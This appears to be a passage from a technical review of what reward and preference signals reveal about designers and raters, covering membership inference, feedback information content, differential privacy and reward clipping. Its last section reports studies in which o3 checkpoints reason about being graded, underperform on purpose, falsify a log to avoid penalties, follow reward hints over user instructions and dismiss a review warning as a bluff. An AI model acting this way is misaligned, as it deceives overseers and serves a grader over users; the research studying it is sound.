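The difference between the methods fits the data-processing inequality. Under PPO, a record can affect the policy only through the reward model's scores on answers the policy writes, so little information about any single record reaches the policy. The movie reviews were harder to attack because the preference was simply for positive reviews. Mistral-7B learned this rule in the first fifth of its first pass through the data, and after that it responded to new records much as it did to old ones.

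The attack requires a reference model, which outsiders normally have only for open models, but it doesn't have to be the exact model that training started from. On Stack Exchange, success was still 0.86 to 0.88 when Feng and colleagues used a related model of a different size. They mention adding noise during training as a possible defense but didn't test it.

A successful membership inference attack shows that a developer used a record in training, but not who made the record. In the Stack Exchange data, the preferred answer was the one with more votes, so a record didn't represent one person's judgment. But an attacker who already knew that someone had rated a pair could learn that this person's judgment was used to train the model.

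### Could a model infer a rater?

None of these experiments tests whether a model can infer anything about its raters, and there is reason to think it would be hard. A reward model trained on pooled choices learns the same score whether 60% of raters always prefer an answer or every rater picks it 60% of the time, and the policy receives only that score.

One person's share of the pooled ratings is also tiny. Suppose 500 raters contribute equally, and one always picks the answer that contains "delve" while the others don't care. That rater's habit raises the average preference from 50% to 50.1%. An observer would need at least 990,000 comparisons to detect the difference with 95% accuracy, and would then know only that someone liked the word. DPO could preserve more information about individual raters because it trains on the records themselves, but the choice in each record carries at most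 one bit. If a rater wrote an unusual prompt, its text could reveal much more about them than the rating does.

A model could more plausibly infer something about raters as a group, but it could do so without learning anything from their ratings. Journalists have written about companies hiring raters in Africa, and a model's pretraining data could include those articles. The data could also include the theory that "delve" came from the raters' dialect, which the model might repeat as fact even though Juzek and Ward found no support for it. To show that a model learned about its raters from their ratings, researchers would have to ask it about them before and after preference training. They would also need to train a second copy on another group's ratings of the same answers, to check that the model's guesses depend on which group rated them.

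## Comparisons, critiques and written feedback against a single score

The raters in the previous two sections mostly just said which of two answers they preferred. Someone judging an answer usually knows more than that, including what went wrong and why it matters. A learner can infer more about the task, and perhaps more about the rater's objective, from feedback that includes more of this knowledge.

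### One wrong answer, six kinds of feedback

One of the four answers to the primes question was 75. Suppose the model reached it in four steps. It listed 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, added the first four to get 26, added the other three to get 49, and added the two totals. The list leaves out 2, but the arithmetic is correct.

| Feedback | Example | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail | 1 |
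| Score from 1 to 10 | 4 | log₂ 10 = 3.3 |
| Comparison with one other answer | 75 is better than 58 | 1 |
| Ranking of all four answers | 77, 77, 75, 58 | log₂ 4! = 4.6 |
| Pass or fail for each step | Wrong, right, right, right | 4 |
| Critique of 30 tokens | "The list leaves out 2, which is prime…" | About 500 |

A ranking of k answers can carry at most log₂ k! bits, because there are k! possible orders. This limit grows faster than the number of answers and reaches 21.8 bits for ten. Ranking ten answers settles 45 pairwise comparisons, but together they carry fewer than 45 bits because many of them follow from the others. The figure for the critique assumes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 17 bits.

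The usable information is lower in every case. A rater with ten scores available rarely uses them equally. If half the answers get a 7, a quarter get an 8, and the rest are split evenly between 6 and 9, the entropy is 1.75 bits instead of 3.3. In the ranking, the order of the two identical answers is arbitrary, so only 12 of the 24 orders are meaningfully different, which leaves 3.6 bits. Step marks depend on each other. If the grader only reports where the first mistake is, there are five possible reports, including "no mistake", which carry at most 2.3 bits.

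The critique's information content falls the most when word choice is excluded. For a reader that predicts English well, each token carries only about 3 bits, so a 30-token critique carries about 90 bits, most of which concern word choice. If the critic could point out any of 20 equally plausible mistakes in this answer, naming one carries 4.3 bits. That is still far more than "fail", which carries almost no information when the model usually gets the question wrong.

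Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, use the same kind of limit to argue that numbers are a bottleneck in training. They write

I(R; Z) ≤ H(R)

where R is the reward and Z is the correct reasoning that the model needs to find. In their example, a model has to solve 2x + 5 = 13. One wrong step is 2x = 13 + 5, and another jumps straight to x = 3. A step grader might give both 0.2, although the model would have to fix them differently.

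The limit is correct. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a number can't separate many kinds of error because it has only one dimension, but that argument is weaker. A score with enough decimal places could encode a whole critique if the learner knew the code. Scores usually convey little about the type of error because graders use few values and assign them by quality.

### Treating every kind of feedback as a choice

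To compare what different kinds of feedback reveal about an objective, a learner needs one way of interpreting all of them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating any feedback as a choice that a person made from a set of options, with better options more likely:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × E[r(ξ)]) / (sum of the same exponential over every option in C)

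- C is the set of options the person could have chosen, and c is the one they chose.
- r is a reward function that might express what the person wants.
- ξ is the robot behavior that an option stands for. Jeon and colleagues call the rule that matches options to behaviors the grounding.
- β measures how reliably the person picks the best option, as in inverse reward design.

The learner then applies Bayes' rule to work out which reward functions would make the observed choice likely. Inverse reward design is the special case in which the options are the rewards that a designer could have written. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviors shown. Praise is interpreted as choosing what the robot did, and punishment as choosing what the person had expected it to do, because people tend to judge performance against their expectations. Feedback can also be unintentional. If a robot enters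 a house and finds a spotless carpet beside a worn path, it can infer that the residents have avoided the carpet.

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug to reach its goal, and its owner switches it off. Reaching the goal is worth 1 to the owner and stopping is worth 0. The robot assigns probability 1/2 to the owner not minding about the rug and 1/2 to crossing it being worth −3 to them. Let β be 2.

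| What the owner wants | Value of letting the robot cross | Chance that the owner switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind about the rug | 1 | 1/(1 + e²) = 12% |
| Wants to protect the rug | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 98% |

By Bayes' rule, the chance that the owner wants to protect the rug rises from 50% to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12), or 89%. The robot's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.5.

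The result depends on what else the owner could have done. Suppose they could also have steered the robot around the rug, which takes longer and so is worth only 0.5. Someone who wanted to protect the rug would probably have done that instead. Switching the robot off is then weaker evidence, and the probability rises only to 75%. Jeon and colleagues similarly argue that when people can choose between several kinds of feedback, the kind they choose is itself informative. They also warn that a learner that assumes the wrong set of options can infer the wrong reward.

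In their tests, demonstrations were the most informative feedback when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. In the rug example, comparing two routes that both end at the goal can show that the owner dislikes one of them, but not that the owner cares about reaching the goal. A demonstration can show this because it is a choice among all possible routes, including those that never reach the goal.

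Written feedback fits the formula too, but it is much harder to ground, because the robot has to know which behaviors are consistent with an instruction like "Avoid the rug". Staying still avoids the rug, but a person who wanted that would have said so. The robot can rule it out only if it knows what else the person could have said.

### A score for every step or every token

A designer can get more numbers out of each answer without using language. A process reward scores each step of the reasoning, and in on-policy distillation a stronger model, the teacher, supplies a score for every token that the student model writes:

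score of a token = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 50% and the student gives it 10%, the score is log₂(50/10), or about +2.3. If the teacher gives it 1% and the student 50%, the score is about −5.6. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* contrasts this per-token score with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model learns a fixed number of bits per episode however many tokens it writes. According to McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, the lab's method reached 70% on a mathematics competition test in 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. Fu, Huang and colleagues write that the method has become increasingly common in training reasoning models and agents.

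Scoring each answer with more numbers doesn't guarantee better results. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student report, Gernitis trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with three kinds of reward, keeping the algorithm the same. The untrained model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

| Reward | What it measured | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One per answer | Whether the final answer was right | 52% |
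| One per step | How plausible the step looked to another model | Peaked at 48%, then fell to about 0 |
| One per token | How likely the teacher was to write the token | 43% |

The step rewards added up over a response, so the model wrote more and more steps until it reached the length limit without giving an answer. The model that scored the steps had no access to the correct answers, so the extra information in its scores was about what plausible reasoning looks like. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, got good results by combining step scores with the result of the final answer and training the step grader alongside the model. Their method reached 81.4% on MATH-500, compared with 74.6% for pass/fail marks alone.

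Gernitis also found that a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning with all three rewards. Each run scored only 1,600 answers, so this is weak evidence about how much information an adapter can hold. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues write in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it is still unclear when a score for every token helps and when it hurts.

A token's score gives information about the teacher. Before training, Gernitis's teacher wrote answers averaging 3,211 tokens and the student's averaged 791. During distillation, the student's answers grew toward the length limit. The scores reveal the designer's objective only through the choice of teacher, and a choice among eight candidates conveys at most 3 bits. The teacher's habits may also reflect the objectives of the people who trained it.

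### Training on language instead of scores

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (*GEPA*, 2025) compared written feedback with reinforcement learning on six tasks, including answering questions from several documents, checking claims and solving competition mathematics. Their method rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. A language model reads the current instructions, a few attempts, their scores and any text the grader produced, such as compiler errors or the criteria an answer failed. It then identifies what went wrong and proposes better instructions.

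With Qwen3 8B, an open model, GEPA averaged 54.9% across the tasks, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 45.2% without training. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, and on one task it found its best instructions after 678. GRPO did better on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

GEPA uses scores as well as written feedback, and it changes the model's instructions instead of its weights, so language isn't its only difference from GRPO. Its search method also matters. On four of the tasks, GEPA improved on the untrained model by 12.4 points when it kept a varied set of instructions, but by only 6.1 when it always built on the highest-scoring instructions so far. The simpler search still beat GRPO, which gained 2.3 points on those tasks, so the text probably helped.

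In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison by taking the critiques and scores from the same language model, GPT-5-nano. They point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become a score of 0.8. They trained a model to produce an answer from a question and the critique that the answer had received. They then put a favorable critique in front of each new question, and the model wrote the kind of answer that would earn it.

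This model averaged 38.7% on five mathematics tests, and a model trained with GRPO on GPT-5-nano's scores averaged 38.4%, so training on the richer feedback worked about as well as training on scores. The method also relied on scores more than the paper's title suggests. Luo and colleagues selected one correct and one incorrect answer to each training question and used scores to decide which critiques counted as favorable.

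The model learned what the critiques meant. On MATH-500 it scored 68.5% after a favorable critique and 17.1% after a very unfavorable one. When the critique mentioned superfluous code, 74% of its answers contained code, compared with 23% after the favorable critique. In the later stage of training, critiques that praised concise answers made the answers shorter and shorter until the researchers removed those critiques. A score could have taught the same preference for short answers, but only by varying with length over many answers.

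*STRIDE* provides the clearest separation of language from other information. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to solve problems and another, the verifier, to criticize each step of the solutions. When the solver failed, it restarted from the steps up to the first error that the verifier had found, with the critiques in its prompt. The reward still depended only on the final answer. They tested the parts separately on MATH-500:

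| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail marks only | 74.6% |
| Restart at the first error, no critique | 74.8% |
| Restart at the first error, with critiques | 78.5% |
| Restart at every step up to the first error, no critiques | 79.1% |
| Restart at every step up to the first error, with critiques | 84.6% |
| The same, plus a numerical reward for each step | 82.6% |

Restarting at several places without critiques accounts for 4.5 of the 10 points gained, and adding the critiques accounts for the other 5.5. Giving GRPO as much computing time as STRIDE hardly changed GRPO's result.

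A verifier model wrote the critiques, and it was rewarded only for judging correctly whether the final answer was right. By the data-processing inequality, the critiques could reveal no more about the answer key than the verifier had learned from those rewards and its earlier training. They were useful because they put what the verifier had learned into a form the solver could use. GPT-5 judged that the verifier located errors correctly 8% of the time at the start of training and 68% at the end, so many of the early critiques were misleading.

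### Whether language reveals more about what people want

None of these experiments measured what the critiques revealed about a designer's objective. "The list leaves out 2" reveals very little about it, since almost any designer would object to that mistake. The critic might also write that a ten-year-old wouldn't understand why 1 isn't on the list. If one designer in a thousand builds tools for children of that age, and only those designers would write this, the remark gives about 10 bits of information about the objective. The mark on 75 gives none, because 75 is wrong whatever the designer wants.

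Sumers, Ho and colleagues (*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, 2020) tested how well a learner can infer preferences from ordinary messages. In their game, a learner steered a robot to collect colored shapes without seeing their values. A teacher who could see the values sent chat messages after each round. An object's color determined whether it was good or bad, and its shape determined how good or bad it was. A learner who knew the 36 possible sets of values would need 5.2 bits to identify the right one. A message that pink squares are the most valuable leaves four possibilities, so it carries 3.2 bits.

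The 104 human teachers gave praise or criticism in 63% of rounds, described what was valuable in 34%, and advised the learner on what it should have done in 6%. They described more at the start and praised more as the learner improved.

Sumers and colleagues then replaced the human learners with programs. A literal program extracted only which objects or actions a message referred to and whether it was positive or negative. A second program did the same but also assumed that mentioning something without comment is a recommendation and that people leave out what doesn't matter. Scores are percentages of the best possible result.

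| Learner | Score with live teachers | Score when learning only from descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Literal program | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| Program with assumptions about how people talk | 42.8 | 58.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | Not tested |

The messages gave both programs the same kind of evidence, and the two assumptions accounted for the difference. Human learners also had the advantage of seeing their scores.

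*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in a later experiment, in which 99 participants acted as mushroom guides for tourists who would visit between one and four patches. Participants could either give an instruction, such as picking a particular mushroom, or describe the value of a feature, such as a color. They preferred instructions for tourists visiting only one patch and descriptions for the others, as the researchers' model predicted.

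An instruction, taken literally, tells a tourist to pick a particular mushroom wherever it is available, and gives no information about the guide's values. A listener that reasons about why the guide chose that instruction can still infer some of them. On the 2,772 pieces of advice, a listener that took the advice literally earned an average reward of 0.79 in future patches, while one that inferred both the guide's values and how far ahead the guide was planning earned 0.94. Most of the improvement came from instructions, where the literal meaning left the most to infer. The listener already knew what every word meant, and the researchers had given it a correct account of the options open to the guide.

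A reader without such knowledge has to learn the language first. Suppose a critic uses 20 made-up words, one for each of 20 possible mistakes. A reader who knows the code gets 4.3 bits from each word. A reader who doesn't know it learns nothing about the mistake at first, and has to work out which of 20! possible codes the critic is using. That takes 61 bits, which means at least 61 pass/fail marks, and many more if most marks are predictable.

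Sumers and colleagues also trained a small neural network for the shapes game, with no prior knowledge of English. They gave it the teachers' true values for 388 rounds and made more examples by swapping colors and shapes. It scored 35.0 with live teachers, about the same as the literal program, though it misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data. A system can therefore learn a narrow vocabulary quickly if someone supplies the right interpretations.

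A reader needs to know much more to use a full critique. Agrawal et al. and Luo et al. both attribute their results partly to what language models already know about language, and neither group tested a model without that knowledge. A system that knew arithmetic but little about people could still use the remark about the missing 2. To use the remark about the ten-year-old, it would have to know what children can understand and why someone might build a tool for them.

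## Hiding an objective with noise, rounding and differential privacy

Written feedback makes training signals more informative. A designer who wants a model to learn little about its overseers could instead make the rewards less precise by adding random noise or rounding them.

### Flipping marks at random

Suppose a designer marks each answer right or wrong, then keeps the mark with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and flips it otherwise. Statisticians call this randomized response, which Warner proposed in 1965 as a way to ask people sensitive questions. With ε = 1, about 73% of marks stay unchanged.

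The scheme satisfies differential privacy, a guarantee about how much one record can change what an observer sees. A method M satisfies it with strength ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Here the record is the true mark, and the output is the mark the learner gets. With ε = 1, if the learner starts with equal probabilities for a pass and a fail, seeing the reported mark can raise the probability of either to at most 73%.

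Each mark now carries little information. At a pass rate of 50%, a reported mark still has one bit of entropy, but H(0.27), or 0.84 bits, comes from the random flips, which leaves 0.16 bits of information about the true mark. The loss is proportionally greater when passes are rare. At a pass rate of 1%, the average information per mark falls from 0.08 bits to 0.007, because about 36 of every 37 reported passes are false.

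Even so, the 5.3 million episodes that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero could carry up to about 850,000 bits after the flips, far more than it takes to single out an objective. But only episodes that distinguish between candidate objectives help identify the right one. Where two candidates would give opposite marks, each reported mark shifts the odds between them by a factor of e, or 2.7, toward the right one 73% of the time and toward the wrong one 27% of the time. After ten such episodes, the right objective is ahead by 4.6 factors of e on average, which is odds of about 100 to 1. Reaching those odds 95% of the time takes about 25 such episodes.

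| ε | Chance of a flip | Most bits per mark | Most bits in 5.3 million marks | Disagreements needed for typical odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.94 | 5.0 million | 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.16 | 850,000 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.0018 | 9,600 | 920 |
| 0.01 | 49.75% | 0.000018 | 96 | 92,000 |

If two objectives disagree in one episode in 1,000, the run contains 5,300 disagreements, which is more than enough to tell the objectives apart at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.01 the learner couldn't tell them apart, but the whole run would then carry at most 96 bits of information in total, including information about which answers are correct.

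The guarantee holds in every row of the table, but it only limits what the learner can infer about one mark. A fixed objective affects every mark on which it differs from the alternatives. When k marks depend on the same secret, the guarantee for that secret weakens from ε to kε. For ten marks at ε = 1, it allows odds of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

Flips also slow training. They shrink any difference between two answers' pass rates to 46% of its true size, so by the squared-gap rule a learner needs about 4.7 times as many marks to detect it. They also add noise on questions the model already answers correctly. If GRPO samples eight answers to a question and all are correct, there is a 92% chance that at least one is wrongly failed, and training then pushes the model away from the wrongly failed answers. These pushes cancel out on average but make each update less reliable.

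### Protecting raters while learning what they want

Most research on private rewards aims to protect the people who supply the judgments. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) treats a rater's choice between two answers as private, and the prompt and answers as public. It studies two arrangements. In the local one, randomized response flips some choices at random before the company training the reward model sees them, which protects raters from the company. In the central one, the company sees the true choices and adds noise once, while fitting the reward model. This protects raters only from people who see the result.

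They want to recover the weights of a reward function that describes the raters' preferences. Fitting the flipped choices as if they were real would make these preferences look weaker than they are, so their training objective corrects for the flips. The error in the weights then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, just as it does without privacy. In their bound, the local scheme multiplies the error by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1 this factor is 2.16, which a company can offset by collecting 4.7 times as many comparisons. In the central scheme, the extra error from privacy shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. With enough raters, anyone who sees the reward model can therefore learn the raters' shared preferences to any accuracy, even though no single choice is exposed.

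*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) also finds that randomizing each choice multiplies the error by a factor that depends on ε. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) studies training in which people's preferences are likewise randomized before anyone else sees them.

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, applied the idea to DPO. Swapping which answer the rater preferred changes only one number in the weight update, which sets how far and which way the weights move along a line that depends on the text of the two answers. Adding noise to that number is therefore enough to hide the preference. If the correct number is ψ, then at ε = 1 their method uses ψ + 0.58 with probability 73% and ψ − 1.58 with probability 27%. The average is exactly ψ, so the errors cancel over many records.

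The evaluation used about 161,000 dialogues that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and measured how often training raised the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one. Qwen2.5-3B reached 63.6% with the method at ε = 1, compared with 64.8% without privacy and 60.3% when the choices were simply flipped. A standard technique that adds noise to the whole update reached only 55%, even with a much weaker privacy guarantee of ε = 16. The method limits how well anyone with the trained model can infer which answer a rater preferred, even if they already know the prompt and both answers. Its score was only 1.2 percentage points lower than without privacy, so the model still learned nearly everything it could from the pooled choices.

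Protecting only a user's choice between answers leaves their prompt exposed. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a user who asks about changing medication and mentions being a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease. These details could identify the user, whichever answer they preferred. Cho and Sun therefore protect the whole record, and they add noise only while training the reward model. Anything the company later does with that reward model gets the same protection, for the same reason that the data-processing inequality holds. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses private reward models to choose between answers to public prompts, which creates new preference data that a company can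 train on.

Raters who answer more than once get weaker protection. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained language models to predict how people in a given region answer the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and gender. Without protection, an attacker with the model's weights had a high chance of telling which region's averaged answers had trained it. The researchers then randomized the label of each training record. They note that the privacy guarantee weakens from ε for someone who contributed one record to nε for someone who contributed n.

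The same weakness affects a region's answer to a single question. Qi and colleagues reworded every question 20 times, so 20 records share one answer, and their method randomizes each record separately. With four options and ε = 1, the true answer would appear about 9.5 times in 20 and each of the others about 3.5 times, so the most common label would usually be the true one. Randomizing once per question and reusing the result would fix this problem but not the larger one, because the region's general outlook affects its answers to all the questions. The method matched the accuracy of unprotected training only when ε was near 10. At ε = 9, it changes fewer than one label in 2,000, so on average fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels would change.

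In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 models with differential privacy to complete film reviews in a positive tone, using an existing sentiment classifier as the reward. The privacy guarantee protects people whose reviews were in the training data from anyone who gets the final model, but it doesn't hide the objective. The largest model's average reward rose from −0.24 before training to 3.20 at ε = 4, compared with 3.45 for the best model trained without privacy. When asked to continue a review that opens with dislike of an actor, the private models still turned positive. Anyone who read a few of their completions could work out what the designers had rewarded.

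Privacy lowered scores more on a second task, summarizing Reddit posts, which used a reward model trained on human preferences. The best private model scored 1.14, and the same model without privacy scored 1.49. Wu and colleagues suggest that the drop was larger because the task was harder, and they expect larger models to narrow the gap.

### Protecting the reward function

A few researchers have tried to hide the reward function itself. *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces* (Wang and Hegde, 2019) does this for Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the future reward of each possible move. The method adds a random smooth curve to these estimates after every update. This guarantees that someone who queries the estimates can hardly tell apart two reward functions that never differ by more than 1. The method protects the owner of the reward function from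 outsiders, but the learning program itself sees the true rewards.

In their test, the agent moves left or right along a line from 0 to 1. The reward is 0.5 in the middle and falls to 0 at both ends. A reversed reward would be 0 in the middle and 0.5 at the ends. The two never differ by more than 0.5, so they are neighbors. At ε = 0.9, the weaker of the two noise levels (the stronger is ε = 0.45), someone who thought the two rewards equally likely could become at most 71% sure which one the agent had. But the estimates also determine where the agent goes. If agents reliably learned to go to the middle under one reward and to the ends under the other, their destination would identify the reward almost every time. So no method that satisfies the guarantee at ε = 0.9 can succeed on both tasks more than about 71% of the time.

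Wang and Hegde tested only the original reward and report a small performance loss at noise levels like the one they used for ε = 0.9. Unless the method often fails on the reversed task, it must protect less than the theorem states. They also note that the guarantee does not hold if training uses the rewards directly to update the policy, as GRPO does. The designer would then have to add noise to the policy too.

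Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested this kind of protection by attacking it. They trained agents to cross 24 icy grid maps, using eight private algorithms and nine values of ε from 0.1 to infinity (no privacy). They used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct each map's rewards from the agent's policy, and measured how far the reconstruction was from the true rewards. The attacker sees the policy and knows the map's layout and how moves work.

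The error didn't depend on ε. Prakash and colleagues conclude that private policies fail to protect the rewards. Some of their maps support this, since the reconstruction picked out the rewarding blocks and an obstacle. But many reward functions fit any one policy, and the attack picks one by a simplicity rule, so even a policy trained without noise gives an imperfect reconstruction. The error could also have stayed flat because the attack was too crude for added noise to make it much worse. The privacy guarantee also covers only small differences between reward functions, such as a change of 1 in the reward of a single square.

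### Rounding and clipping

Random noise averages out, but rounding can remove a distinction permanently. Yang and colleagues used game rewards of 10 points for success and −10 for failure, with a length penalty of up to 2. If they had rounded each result to the nearest 10, a win with the full penalty would have gone from 8 back up to 10. No amount of training would then reveal the length limit, but the model would also have no reason to write shorter responses, which was the purpose of the penalty.

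Clipping caps rewards at a maximum and minimum. The best-known example comes from DeepMind's first agents for Atari games, in 2013 to 2015, whose designers turned every gain in score into a reward of 1 and every loss into −1. They did this so that the same training settings would work for games with very different scores, not to hide anything, but the agents lost information about the size of each gain.

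In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points, and the four ghosts that the player can eat after a power pellet are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Eating all four ghosts earns 3,000 points, and eating 20 pellets earns 200. Clipping reduces each of these rewards to 1, so the four ghosts are worth 4 in total and the 20 pellets are worth 20. An agent that had to choose between them would go for the pellets, even though its designers judged it by the game's real score. Clipping hid how much the designers valued a ghost by changing the agent's task.

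Rounding a reward doesn't always hide its small terms. In Hopper, the penalty for effort is at most 0.003 points per step. Suppose the reward is rounded to the nearest 0.1 and the robot moves at 0.051 meters per second. With no effort, its reward is 1.051, which rounds to 1.1. With full effort, it is 1.048, which rounds to 1.0. A learner that knows its own speed could find the penalty from a few steps near such rounding boundaries. Steps at other speeds would show no difference, so the learner would need more steps to find the penalty than it would without rounding. Rounding hides a term completely only if the term never changes the rounded reward, and then the term can't influence training either.

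### The least that a useful reward reveals

The same limit applies to every method of hiding. Let G, T and R stand for the objective, the tasks and the rewards, as before, and let B be the model's behavior after training. If the objective affects the behavior only through the rewards, the data-processing inequality gives

I(G; B | T) ≤ I(G; R | T)

Suppose a designer might want any of eight behaviors, all equally likely given the tasks, and training reliably produces the right one. The behavior then identifies the designer's choice, which takes 3 bits, so the rewards must have carried at least 3 bits about it. If training is less reliable, fewer bits may be enough, but the designer gets the wrong behavior more often. The designer could supply some of the bits by choosing among finished models instead of through the rewards, but anyone who studied the chosen model could still learn them.

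A designer can get close to this minimum without noise by using a reward that depends on the objective only where the wanted behavior does. A right-or-wrong check on arithmetic is one such reward, and flipping a quarter of its marks would slow learning without hiding anything more about the objective. Noise is better suited to protecting something that affects only a few marks, such as one rater's opinion. A standard check hides the objective only if designers with different objectives want the same behavior on the tasks. A designer who wants soothing answers where others want blunt ones has to reward soothing answers, and a learner could detect that after enough comparisons.

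A designer can keep private anything that doesn't need to affect the reward, such as their name, their reasons for wanting a behavior, the product they plan to build, and what they would do if the model misbehaved. They can also keep private their wishes about situations that never come up in training, although the model then has to generalize to those situations without guidance. The same is true of how strongly they hold a preference, unless training has to weigh it against another one, as a car's reward must weigh reaching the destination against avoiding a crash.

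Mistakes and quirks in the checker can still reveal some of these facts. Random flips can also be detected, since a model that is marked wrong 27% of the time on sums it can't get wrong has evidence that somebody is altering its marks.

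## Language models that reason about their graders

A model could work out that somebody was altering its grades only if it represented that something was grading it. Several studies from 2026 found that language models trained heavily on rewards represent a grader. Some of these models also act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. It is less clear whether the models learned those beliefs from the rewards themselves.

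### What o3 wrote about being graded

Researchers can search a reasoning model's chain of thought for mentions of graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, did this with OpenAI's o3. They compared checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only to make o3 more capable and came before any safety training.

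They looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. In tabletop games, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model can metagame without knowing whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and its guesses about the grader can be wrong.

Metagaming increased during this training, both on hard engineering tasks and in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has a reason not to. The share of alignment-test samples in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stretch of training included no alignment tests, so its rewards can't have taught o3 about them directly. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise either, because in one test metagaming increased steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same.

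The incentives in the prompt also mattered. In a test of deliberate underperformance, o3 wrote more and more about being evaluated during training when the prompt warned that a score above a certain threshold would block the model's release. This increase did not occur when the prompt instead warned that a score below the threshold would block release.

Safety training had uneven effects. The table compares the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released:

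| Alignment test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log to avoid penalties | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The fall in the log test may have happened because the model learned to be honest for good reasons, or because it learned not to write about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. Written metagaming is rare in real use. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, which came from different models.

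### A hint against an instruction

Alignment tests use complicated scenarios, so it's hard to tell which part a model is responding to. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) therefore describes a much simpler test on the same o3 checkpoints. The prompt asks for one kind of number, odd or even, and an extra field hints that the other kind earns the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3.

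Over training, o3 increasingly followed the hint when the field was called "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss". So the model was responding to the field's meaning, not just to any odd detail in the prompt. The late checkpoint followed hints even when they were written in a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. It also sometimes followed hints when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned, and when warned that a person would review the reasoning behind any violation. In some of those cases, the model reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

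No reward was at stake here. A field in the prompt gave one bit of information about which number would score, and o3 increasingly followed it over the user's request. But a prompt that contradicts itself also looks like a puzzle, and a model could follow the hint because it concludes that whoever wrote the prompt wanted it to. In that case, the model would be misreading the user's wishes rather than preferring to satisfy the grader.

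### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, avoided this problem by putting the information into the model's weights instead of its prompt. The study defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want, just as the CoinRun agents looked correct while the coin stayed at the end of the level. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and checked whether its behavior changed to match.

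They used synthetic document fine-tuning, the same method Sheshadri and colleagues used to teach a model fictional reward-model biases. The invented documents made claims about trivial choices in Python code, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop. The documents described only what people or graders preferred and never showed a model acting on those preferences, because the trained model could have imitated that behavior.

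Early trials, in which the documents gave only one party's preference, failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns that the grader rewards comprehensions may conclude that users want them too.

Højmark and colleagues therefore gave every model two parties with opposite preferences. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on about 20 million tokens. In one copy's documents, the grader (G) rewards a feature f and the other party (D) prefers its opposite, ¬f. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

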